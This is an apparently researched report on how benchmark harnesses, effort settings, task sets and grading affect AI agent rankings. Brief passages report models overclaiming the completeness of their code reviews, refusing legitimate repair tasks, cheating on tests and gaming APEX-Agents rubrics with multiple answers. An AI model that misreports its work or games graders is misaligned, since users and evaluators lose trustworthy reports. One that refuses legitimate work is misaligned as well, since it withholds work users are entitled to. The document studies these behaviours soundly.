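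Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, either requiring or prohibiting subagents (extra agents that take on part of the work). When a review was incomplete, the stronger models in each family were about as likely to mislead the user by overclaiming as the weaker ones. With subagents required, more reviews covered every file, but the reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest.

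Good conduct on one test also doesn't guarantee good conduct on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were the least likely to disclose a gap in their reviews, while its GPT-6.2 models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's results. The two groups are a generation apart, so OpenAI may have improved its models in between, but a buyer who cares about both kinds of conduct still needs a test of each.

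### When a model refuses

One Rails task was worded like a report from a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Claude Fable 5 refused it in all three runs. Kryukov and Petrov scored the refusals as failures, which left Fable with 57 passes in 63 runs (90%), one pass fewer than Claude Opus 5. They note that Fable might otherwise have led with about 95%.

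A refusal can be counted as a failure because the user asked for a repair and didn't get one. Kryukov and Petrov wrote each request the way a developer would file it, so real users could run into the same refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash also refused a task because of how a bug report described a flaw in the site's redirects. Both refused tasks were legitimate repairs. The 90% figure is more useful for someone choosing a model for this kind of work.

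The argument against counting refusals as failures is that a refusal gives little evidence about ability. Fable might have fixed the same flaw if the request had been worded differently, and a low score would then lead readers to underestimate what it can do. This matters most when testers want to know how dangerous a model could be, which is why UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards in their cyberattack tests. Counting every refusal as a failure also favours a model that never refuses, even when it should.

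Leaving refusals out also causes a problem, because the models are no longer scored on the same tasks. Smyth and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused all three of their code reviews. Its results cover only the two reviews of written documents, where agents tended to read the smallest share of the material. Its score of 0% for opening every file therefore can't be compared with the other models' scores, which cover all five reviews.

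A fair way to measure ability is to exclude any task that one model refused from every model's score. On the other 20 Rails tasks, Fable passed 57 of 60 runs, or 95%. Opus passed 58 runs across all 21 tasks, but up to three of those were on the task Fable refused, so it passed between 55 and 58 of the same 60. Fable has the higher pass rate only if Opus passed the refused task at least twice.

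## How much of the variation in scores comes from the model

Several teams have now run every model they tested in every harness they tested, so the same results can be used to compare how much scores vary between models and between harnesses. Scores should vary a lot between models and very little between harnesses if a model's tier decides its pass rate, but about equally between each if the harness matters as much as the model.

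### Splitting a grid of scores

Such a grid has a row for each model, a column for each harness and a score in each cell. The standard way to split it, analysis of variance, treats every score as a sum:

score = grand mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The grand mean is the average of all the cells. A model's effect is its average over all the harnesses minus the grand mean, and a harness's effect is its average over all the models minus the grand mean. The interaction is what is left of a cell's score after subtracting the grand mean and both effects. It is positive when a model does better in a harness than expected from their two averages.

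Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on code repair, and the nine scores average 58.1%. GLM-5.1 averages 58.2% across the harnesses, so its effect is only +0.1 percentage points. The full harness averages 63.2% across the models, an effect of +5.1 points. Together, these effects predict a score of about 63.2% for GLM-5.1 in the full harness. It scored 65.5%, so the interaction is +2.3 points.

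Squaring each kind of effect and adding it up over the nine cells gives the amount of variation that belongs to each:

model: 5.1

harness: 150.1

interaction: 16.3

total: 171.4

The model therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation, the harness for 88% and the interaction for 9%. Zhang and colleagues did not publish these shares, which are a new calculation from their scores. They reported that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that a ratio of this kind counts the interaction on both sides:

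average variance between harnesses = (150.1 + 16.3) / 9 = 18.5

average variance between models = (5.1 + 16.3) / 9 = 2.4

So about three quarters of the "variance between models" is really interaction. On average, the three models were less than two points apart.

### The same split on ShellBench

Koc and colleagues split the variation in ShellBench scores in the same way, using the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation, which appears to contradict the 3% above. They also repeated the split for the five best models. The last two rows of this table extend these results and were calculated by applying the same formula to their published scores.

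| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 95.7% | 0.36% | 4.0% |
| Top five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Top four | 14.6% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Top three | 1.7% | 55.4% | 43.0% |

Every row includes the same harnesses. Leaving out the weaker models removes most of the variation between models, so the harnesses account for a larger share of what remains. Leaving out Muse Wonder Full alone, which finished 11 points behind the fourth-placed model, lowers the models' share of the variation from 66% to 15%.

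The model share also depends on which harnesses are included. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both did unusually badly in Claude Code, and leaving out that harness raises the model share among the top three from 2% to 37%.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared closely matched models in harnesses built to differ, while Koc and colleagues compared models that scored from 19% to 63% in five finished products. Each team could have moved its result a long way towards the other's by choosing different models or harnesses, so neither 3% nor 96% applies to agents in general.

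Differences in points generalize better than shares of the variation. In the median ShellBench harness, the best and worst of the eleven models were 45.7 points apart, while the median model scored 6.2 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Among the top five models, these gaps were 15.2 and 9.9 points. The harness matters little when choosing between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, but it needs to be considered when choosing between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

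### Small averages that hide large effects

Koc and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of harness had little effect holds only for the harness averages. Four of the five are within 0.2 points of each other, and Claude Code is a little over two points behind. But the interaction between model and harness accounts for eleven times as much of the variation as the harness alone, because a harness that suits some models can lower the scores of others, and these effects cancel out in the averages.

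The interaction is clearest in Claude Code, where Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average and Sol 8.2 points below, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4.0 points above and Kimi K3.1 Pro 3.8 points above. Chance would account for less than a fifth of the interaction, since a configuration's score typically varied by about two points between repeated attempts.

Some of the variation comes from runs that left no files. In 55 of the 59 configurations, this happened in at most 2% of runs. Muse Wonder Full left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, and Gemini 4 Carbon left none in about 13% of its runs in both Pi and Claude Code, the two harnesses where it scored lowest. Astra and Sol left files in about 99% of their Claude Code runs, so the OpenAI models' trouble with that harness must have another cause. All three OpenAI models made well over twice as many tool calls in Claude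 Code as they did on average.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in medical work. They ran five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses on 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials. They served every model themselves with the same software, so differences between providers could not affect the results. They ran each configuration three times on each task, which let them separate random differences between runs from the interaction between model and harness. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

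For two of the task types, Wang and colleagues also measured how often an agent gave an answer that the grader could score. A model's answer rate differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, its average score usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. So the harness mostly affected whether the agent finished, and much less the quality of its answers. For example, 50 of Qwen3.6 35B's 96 calculation runs in a harness called ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit.

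The split also depends on the task. When agents had to find a fact in a patient history too long for the model's context, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variation, which makes sense because the harness controls what gets into the context. On long data workflows such as screening patients for clinical trials, agents rarely succeeded, and differences between repeated runs accounted for more of the variation (40%) than differences between models (36%).

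To see where interactions come from, Wang and colleagues built a simple harness with parts they could switch off one at a time. One part showed the model a written plan at every turn. On the browser tasks, removing it cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from 18% to roughly zero and shortened its typical run from about 176 turns to 63. Qwen3.6 35B's score did not change. A benchmark whose harness displays a plan would therefore raise GPT-OSS's score relative to Qwen's without any change in the models themselves.

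### Ten models in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider grid of ten models and seven harnesses on 274 tasks in areas such as business operations and software engineering. Each task has three to seven parts. The grader gives credit for each part the agent completes, but gives none if the agent does something prohibited, such as disclosing sensitive data. The paper reports both the average credit and the share of tasks with full credit, which is closer to a pass rate.

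They do not give variance shares, but their published scores are enough to calculate them:

| Measure | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Partial credit, without the two small models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Full credit, all ten models | 33% | 11% | 56% |

Excluding the two small models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, lowers the share of variation that comes from the model, as excluding the weaker models did in ShellBench. Counting only complete work also lowers it. By that standard, the models average between 23% and 29%, and the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. For example, GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex.

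The 56% is probably too high. Yao and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task, so the interaction includes the luck of single runs, which could make up as much as two thirds of it. But some of the interaction is real, because it carried over to new tasks and luck would not have. When Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on others, the full-credit rate was about 2.6 points higher than with one harness for every model.

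Qwen3.8 27B is the most extreme case. Of the ten models, it had the highest full-credit rate in Claude Code and in Codex, and the lowest in Goose and in Nanobot. Part of the reason is that Qwen tried to use tools that Goose doesn't have. In the 261 Goose runs that the team inspected, it made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, 68 of them to a file reader. Other models read the same files through the command line.

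Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average credit varied less between harnesses, but this pattern disappears when only full credit counts. On ShellBench, which also gives no partial credit, the top five models varied more than the rest. It is therefore unclear whether the harness will matter less as models improve. A strong model may complete most of a task in any harness and still need a suitable one to complete all of it.

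### Two harnesses per model

In the largest comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per configuration. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores. After adjusting for these differences, they estimated that the best and worst models were 45 points apart and the best and worst harnesses 9 points apart, a ratio of 5.2.

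This is strong evidence that a large difference in capability affects scores on many kinds of task. It is weaker evidence about the harness, because the study didn't run every model in every harness. Each model ran in Terminus-2, the plain command-line harness, and in its own vendor's harness, but no Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code. If GPT models do better in Codex than in Terminus-2, Codex may be a better harness for any model, or it may only suit GPT models, and the study can't be used to distinguish the two. The models also ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide gap in their scores was close to certain.

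Shi and colleagues then put together Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks, and ran nine models on it, each in Terminus-2 and one other harness. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other harness was their own vendor's, and for the remaining six models it was Claude Code. The three that ran in their own vendors' harnesses scored highest and gained the most over Terminus-2:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Vendor's harness |
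|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 13.4% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. But GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 passed one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, so comparing scores across columns could put these two models in the wrong order.

### Harnesses that do the model's work

A harness can also remove the score differences between models altogether. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent must fetch every page, retry after errors, drop duplicates and subtotals, and submit a clean list. On the published leaderboard, two frontier models tied at 97.5, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

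The reason was that the harness did nearly everything, including retrying, removing duplicates and submitting. In a follow-up test on the duplicates task, seven models submitted byte-identical, correct lists. When the team gave those jobs to the models instead of the harness, four models still produced perfect lists, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The models and the task were the same, but the model accounted for none of the variation before this change and much of it afterwards.

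The zeros exaggerate the gap a little, because in the new arrangement a model has to write out the whole cleaned list itself, and some of the weaker models failed at that step rather than at handling errors. More help from a harness doesn't always narrow the gaps between models. In the grid from Zhang and colleagues, the three code-repair models' scores were furthest apart in the full harness, which had the most checks.

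In the same audit, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, using the four harnesses that come with it. The harnesses differ in how they prompt the model to reason and call tools. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 27 points. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and came last in another. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variation in scores and the model for 0.8%.

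The tau-bench shares are tiny because they describe single runs, where most of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty. ShellBench's shares describe averages over 100 tasks, so the difficulty of individual tasks no longer adds to the variation. The 0.8% and 95.7% figures therefore can't be compared directly, and only the order of the two tau-bench figures is informative. Even that order is uncertain, because each model attempted 15 tasks once in each harness. A difference of 27 points is four tasks, and none of the differences the team tested was statistically significant.

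### Reasoning effort as a second setting

Reasoning effort is a third dimension of every grid described so far. Most of the studies used a single setting per model, but Koc and colleagues varied it. For comparison, the last column of this table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harnesses.

| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Change in points | Best minus worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
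| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.8% | 48.9% | +19.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3% | 52.9% | +14.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 43.1% | +14.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 64.3% | +4.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.4% | 63.0% | +3.6 | 11.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | +2.9 | 5.3 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 47.8% | +0.4 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 56.3% | −4.1 | 9.6 |

Effort mattered more than the harness for Sonnet, Opus and Kimi, but less for the three leaders. Because models respond so differently, the effort setting can change their ranking. Sonnet ranked ninth of the twelve models at the lowest effort and sixth at the highest, where it passed Muse Wonder Full. Gemini was 0.2 points behind the leader at the lowest effort and 8 points at the highest.

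Gemini's decline at higher effort came mostly from one harness, Pi, where its score fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. In the other four harnesses, its score fell by 1.3 points on average, and in Codex it rose. On ARC-AGI-3, the effort setting also affected scores far more in the standard harness than in the adapted one.

Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their models date from 2025. They also ran most configurations only once, so many of the small drops could be luck. ShellBench has about 1,500 runs for each model at each effort level, and eleven of its twelve models did better at the highest level than at the lowest. ShellBench is the better guide for current models, at least on everyday tasks. Neither study justifies assuming that a particular model will improve with higher effort.

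Many studies use each vendor's default effort setting, as Shi and colleagues did for Harbor-Index, so the measured effect of the model includes the vendor's choice of default. On ShellBench, Sonnet trailed Opus by 9 points on average, but Sonnet at its highest effort beat Opus at its lowest by more than 10 points. Someone who compared only those two settings would attribute the gap to the models and rank them in the wrong order.

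### When a ranking from one harness can be trusted

ShellBench's scores can show how often one harness gives a misleading order. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so five harnesses give 275 comparisons. The table counts the comparisons in which two models' order in one harness was the reverse of their order by five-harness average.

| Gap between the two averages | Pairs | Comparisons | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
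| Under 5 points | 11 | 55 | 13 |
| 5 to 12 points | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| Over 12 points | 36 | 180 | 0 |

(Three more comparisons in the first row were ties. The averages include the harness being checked, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it is.)

When two models' scores differed by more than 12 points, each of the five harnesses ranked them in the right order. When the gap was below 5 points, a single harness got the order wrong about a quarter of the time. All four reversals in the middle row involve Muse Wonder Full, which did unusually well in Pi and badly in Claude Code. These thresholds apply only to these tasks and harnesses, and a less complete harness could reverse larger gaps.

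A large gap between models can also mislead when one of them can't operate the harness properly. On Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8 27B scored 27 points below Gemma 4 31B in Goose but above it in four other harnesses. This kind of failure usually shows up in the logs as calls to tools that don't exist, runs that leave no output, or an unusual number of timeouts. A tester who finds many of these should attribute the low score to a fault in the connection between model and harness until another harness confirms the score.

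Rankings from a vendor's own harness need particular care when they include a competitor's models. Astra beat Fable by 4.7 points in OpenAI's Codex but lost to it by 7.6 points in Anthropic's Claude Code. Of the five harnesses, OpenClaw produced scores closest to the models' overall averages, typically deviating by 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for Claude Code. That makes it the best candidate for a neutral harness, although several of the study's authors, including Koc, help maintain it. Even in OpenClaw, Sol finished ahead of Astra, so anyone choosing between models this close needs to run both in the harness and at the effort level they plan to use.

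## Whether the order of models holds from one set of tasks to another

Changing the tasks is a harder test of a ranking than changing the harness. Agents should rank in much the same order on any set of tasks if they differ mainly in one general ability, but the order can change from one set to another if they have many separate abilities.

### How difficulty changes the size of a gap

Even on a single ladder, the gap between two models' pass rates changes with the tasks. The government testers' formula takes a simpler form in different units:

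P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance of passing, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A model passes half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of passing by e. For two models with abilities of 2 and 1, the formula gives:

| Difficulty | Ability 2 | Ability 1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
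| −3 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

The difference in ability between the models is the same in every row, but a tester who used only very easy or very hard tasks could easily conclude that the models are equally able.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

BrowseComp, in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts, is almost too easy to separate current models. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks, extended the benchmark with new questions, and its *APEX Benchmarks* compares scores on the two versions.

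| Model | Original | Extended | Extended score predicted from one ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | (used to set the difficulty) |

The five models' pass rates span 6 points on the original version and 26 points on the extended one. The last column is a new calculation of how much of this wider spread the formula can explain. If the new questions are simply harder, every model's odds of passing should fall by the same factor. Luna's odds fell from 4.99 (0.833/0.167) to 0.89 (0.472/0.528), a factor of 5.6, so the prediction divides the other models' odds by 5.6 too.

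The prediction is within four points of the actual scores for Sol, Opus and DeepSeek, but Sonnet scored 19 points above it. Leaked answers are one possible reason. The testing company Vals AI argues in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that BrowseComp rewards memorised knowledge and leaked answers more than search. If Sonnet had relied on these less than the other models did, new questions would have lowered its score less.

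Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) combines eight benchmarks in finance, coding, law and tax, weighting each sector by its share of US GDP. In 2026, Vals AI removed CaseLaw, a legal benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified, which had both become saturated and no longer separated the models well.

The index also includes Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a very hard test in which agents produce documents such as memos and contracts. In the table of 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index but has the lowest score on this benchmark among the index's top 15 models, at 5.0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest of the 15, at 27.1%.

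If models kept the same order on every set of tasks, a hard test would shrink Fable's lead but would not put it last. Fable's line of models is also not weak on hard tasks in general. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 38.8% and came first of eight in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a test on private company code, although that test has only ten tasks.

Whether Fable or Argon scores higher depends on the type of work. Fable beats Argon on all five finance and coding benchmarks, and Argon beats Fable on all three in law and tax. Fable finishes ahead overall because finance and coding make up 89% of the index. If the eight benchmarks were weighted equally, Gemini 4 Neon would come first and Fable seventh.

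### Claude Sonnet 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra

The clearest reversal is between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On ShellBench, Sonnet came ninth of twelve models with 37.9%, far behind Astra's 62.5%. On the Vals Index, Sonnet is second with 69.5% and Astra is eleventh with 63.6%. Sonnet is ahead of Astra on all eight of the index's benchmarks, by 3 to 21 points, so the index's weights don't explain the reversal.

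Sonnet also did well on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It led with 75.5% until Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. When Sonnet was first, the fifth-placed model had 65.8% and Astra was not in the top five.

ShellBench's detailed results show how much of the reversal different conditions could explain. The third row of this table is a new estimate, calculated from the share of fully correct runs that broke a safety criterion.

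| ShellBench runs compared | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 37.9% | 62.5% | 24.6 |
| Without the file-naming and out-of-date criteria | 56.8% | 74.7% | 17.9 |
| Correctness criteria only | 43% | 67% | 24 |
| Highest effort | 48.9% | 64.3% | 15.4 |
| Highest effort, in Claude Code | 49.7% | 57.3% | 7.6 |

Reasoning effort explains a good part of the gap. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* states that every model runs at maximum effort, while Koc and colleagues averaged results from low, medium and high effort. Sonnet gained 5 points from low to medium and another 14 from medium to high, so it might have gained more at the "max" setting Mercor used. Vals AI lists about 79 million tokens per test for Sonnet and 8 million for Astra. Sonnet may therefore need much more reasoning than Astra to perform at its best.

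**The harness** matters too, since half of the remaining gap disappears in Claude Code. But Astra was ahead in all five harnesses at the highest effort, and its worst combination of harness and effort (53.7%) beat Sonnet's best (51.0%). APEX-Agents uses a different harness, with a limit of 100 turns and three hours per run. Mercor (2026) warns that results with another step budget may not be comparable with its leaderboard.

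Grading accounts for some of the gap, but a biased judge is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, judged most of ShellBench. Fourteen of the 100 tasks were outside the main judged group, and code tests graded ten of those 14. Astra's lead on the 14 tasks was also about 25 points. If Astra had no lead on the ten code-graded tasks, its lead on the other four would have to be about 86 points.

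On other tests, however, grading rules can change the order of models. In July 2026, Mercor found that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to tasks that had only one. The old rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new judge that gives no credit for such responses, which lowered some older models' pass@1 scores by more than 20%. The order also depends on the measure used. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test on pass@1, but Astra had the highest pass^4, at 56.3%.

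Differences in model version are unlikely to explain the change in order, because the ShellBench runs and the Vals table both date from November. Sonnet was already ahead of Astra on the Vals Index on 6 October, before the latest revision of the index.

The type of task is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the remaining difference. ShellBench consists of everyday errands, and the typical run took between one and three minutes, depending on the harness. APEX-Agents and the Vals Index contain long professional tasks. ShellBench's safety criteria explain little of the difference, since Astra's lead is nearly as large on correctness alone.

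Bennett and colleagues show how a model's search habits can affect its scores on one kind of task. On APEX-Agents, an agent often has to search emails and messages to find out which method a client or employer prefers. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Kimi K3 gained more than any other model when it did search. A test that put the same information in the request would remove the disadvantage of searching less often.

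No published test has run Sonnet and Astra on both kinds of task with the same harness, effort and grading, so the exact contribution of each cause is unknown.

### How often two task sets disagree

All twelve ShellBench models also appear on the Vals Index. Of the 66 pairs of models, 17 are in the opposite order on the index, including eight of the 42 pairs that were more than 12 points apart on ShellBench. None of the comparisons with a gap that large reversed when only the harness changed.

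Some of the eight reversed pairs are nearly tied on the index. In four of them, the model that lost on ShellBench leads by more than 5 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The index and ShellBench also differ in harness, effort and grading, so the difference in tasks may not explain every reversal.

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ShellBench and the Vals Index it is 0.61, or 0.70 when only the highest effort on ShellBench is counted.

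Models tend to rank in a similar order on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compared many pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of that agreement probably comes from progress over time. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2024 on almost any test, which raises the correlation even if models of the same age rank differently from one benchmark to another.

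Bennett and colleagues also report that APEX-Agents mostly ranks models in the same order as other benchmarks, and they welcome the exceptions. They argue that if all benchmarks gave the same order, none would reveal a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. This is a good argument for publishing several scores, but it does not help a reader decide whether a given exception reflects a strength or an accident of the test.

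### Why more tasks may not fix a ranking

When a ranking is uncertain, evaluators usually add tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works, using about 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate model. The paper also analyses a smaller set of results from Harbor-Index.

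Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. It treats the log-odds of passing as a sum of effects:

log-odds = average + benchmark + task + model + harness + interactions

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, the same scale as "ability − difficulty" above. If a model beats its rivals on many benchmarks, the method attributes the advantage to the model. If it beats them on only one, the method attributes most of the advantage to an interaction between that model and that benchmark, and leaves that part out when predicting results on a new benchmark. The method can separate the two because nine models ran on every benchmark and one harness ran on eight of the nine.

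Hardy and colleagues then calculate how reliably a test ranks models. For a single benchmark with t tasks and h harnesses:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. MT measures how much their relative strength changes from task to task, MH measures how much it changes from harness to harness, and R is the remaining variation. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences.

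If M = 1, MT = 4, MH = 1 and R = 3.3, the reliability with 50 tasks in two harnesses is 0.62. Adding tasks shrinks MT/t and R/(t × h), but MH/h stays at 0.5, so the reliability can't rise above 0.67 however many tasks are added. With 25 tasks in four harnesses, which takes the same number of runs, the reliability is 0.69.

The real benchmarks behaved similarly. Their reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same benchmarks ranked complete configurations much more reliably, at 0.94 to 0.99, because the test is then also meant to measure how well the harness suits the model.

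A general ranking of models is more reliable when the tasks are spread over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for tasks from one benchmark and 0.75 for the same number of tasks spread over all nine. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, while the full set cost more than $47,000.

Running the models on more tasks like those in ShellBench would therefore give a more precise estimate of Astra's lead on that kind of task, but it would not show whether Astra is better at tax research.

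The individual figures are uncertain because most benchmarks had only two harnesses. For example, Hardy and colleagues estimate that agreement between two harnesses on the order of models would be 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The case against relying on more tasks alone is stronger than these figures because it follows from the formula whenever changing the harness or benchmark affects some models more than others.

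They also checked their estimates of general model strength against four outside benchmarks. The estimates put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the benchmarks did, compared with about 73% for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. (These percentages are converted from the rank correlations they report, ignoring ties.) Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the result suggests that a general ability exists and that a simple average measures it poorly.

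### Putting agents on a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to measure such an ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test, which aims to measure a broad ability instead of particular skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. This puts models on one scale even if they haven't been run on all the same benchmarks.

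Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope to the formula for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale (145.4) but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
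|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A 10-point difference in capability corresponds to a difference of 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A model can therefore have a much larger lead on one benchmark than on another without being especially suited to it. But the slopes are always positive, so the expected order of the models is the same on every benchmark. A reversal like that of Sonnet and Astra necessarily counts as noise in the index, even if it comes from a real difference in skills.

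Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because tests that are too easy or too hard for a model provide little information about its capability.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built a scale for coding agents that predicts individual tasks. They add the model's ability to the harness's:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)))

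They fitted this to public results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a set of software optimisation tasks. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

| What they predicted | Simple baseline | Their prediction | Same kind of scale, fitted to all the results |
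|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings of known models and harnesses, SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| New pairings of known models and harnesses, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.91 |
| A new benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.91 |

The high accuracy of the predictions for new pairings comes mostly from knowing which tasks are hard. The baseline in the first two rows uses only each task's average pass rate and no information about the agent.

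The weaker results on new benchmarks aren't strong evidence against a single scale of model ability. The data used for the prediction included no attempts at those tasks, so Ge and colleagues had to estimate their difficulty from the task descriptions, tests and reference solutions. When they included the actual results, one scale for all four benchmarks reached 0.91, almost the same as separate scales for SWE-bench Pro and GSO (0.92 each).

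Coding agents may therefore come close to having a single ranking across benchmarks. But all four benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so the study can't show whether the same ranking would hold for office tasks or legal research. The accuracy measure also depends mainly on large differences in task difficulty and model ability, so it could stay high even if models of similar strength often swapped ranks.

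The formula also assumes that a harness helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for particular harnesses. ShellBench suggests this has already happened for some models, since Claude Code lowered Astra's score and raised Sonnet's.

A common scale can still reduce the number of tasks needed to assess a new configuration. Ge and colleagues used their formula to predict the ability of 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, then updated each estimate as results came in. Before a pairing had attempted any tasks, the prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the prediction no longer helped, because the pairing's own results had outweighed it.

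## Which differences are larger than the noise in runs and grading

Two models can change rank order even if the models, the harness and the type of task stay the same. A second run may go differently, another set of equally good tasks may suit the other model, and a second judge may disagree with the first. A gap between two scores is evidence of a difference between the models only if it is larger than this noise alone would produce.

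### How far apart two scores must be

The standard error measures how far a score would typically fall from its true value if testers repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind. For a configuration that passes a share p of n tasks, with one run each:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 60% pass rate on 100 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The true pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 50% to 70%.

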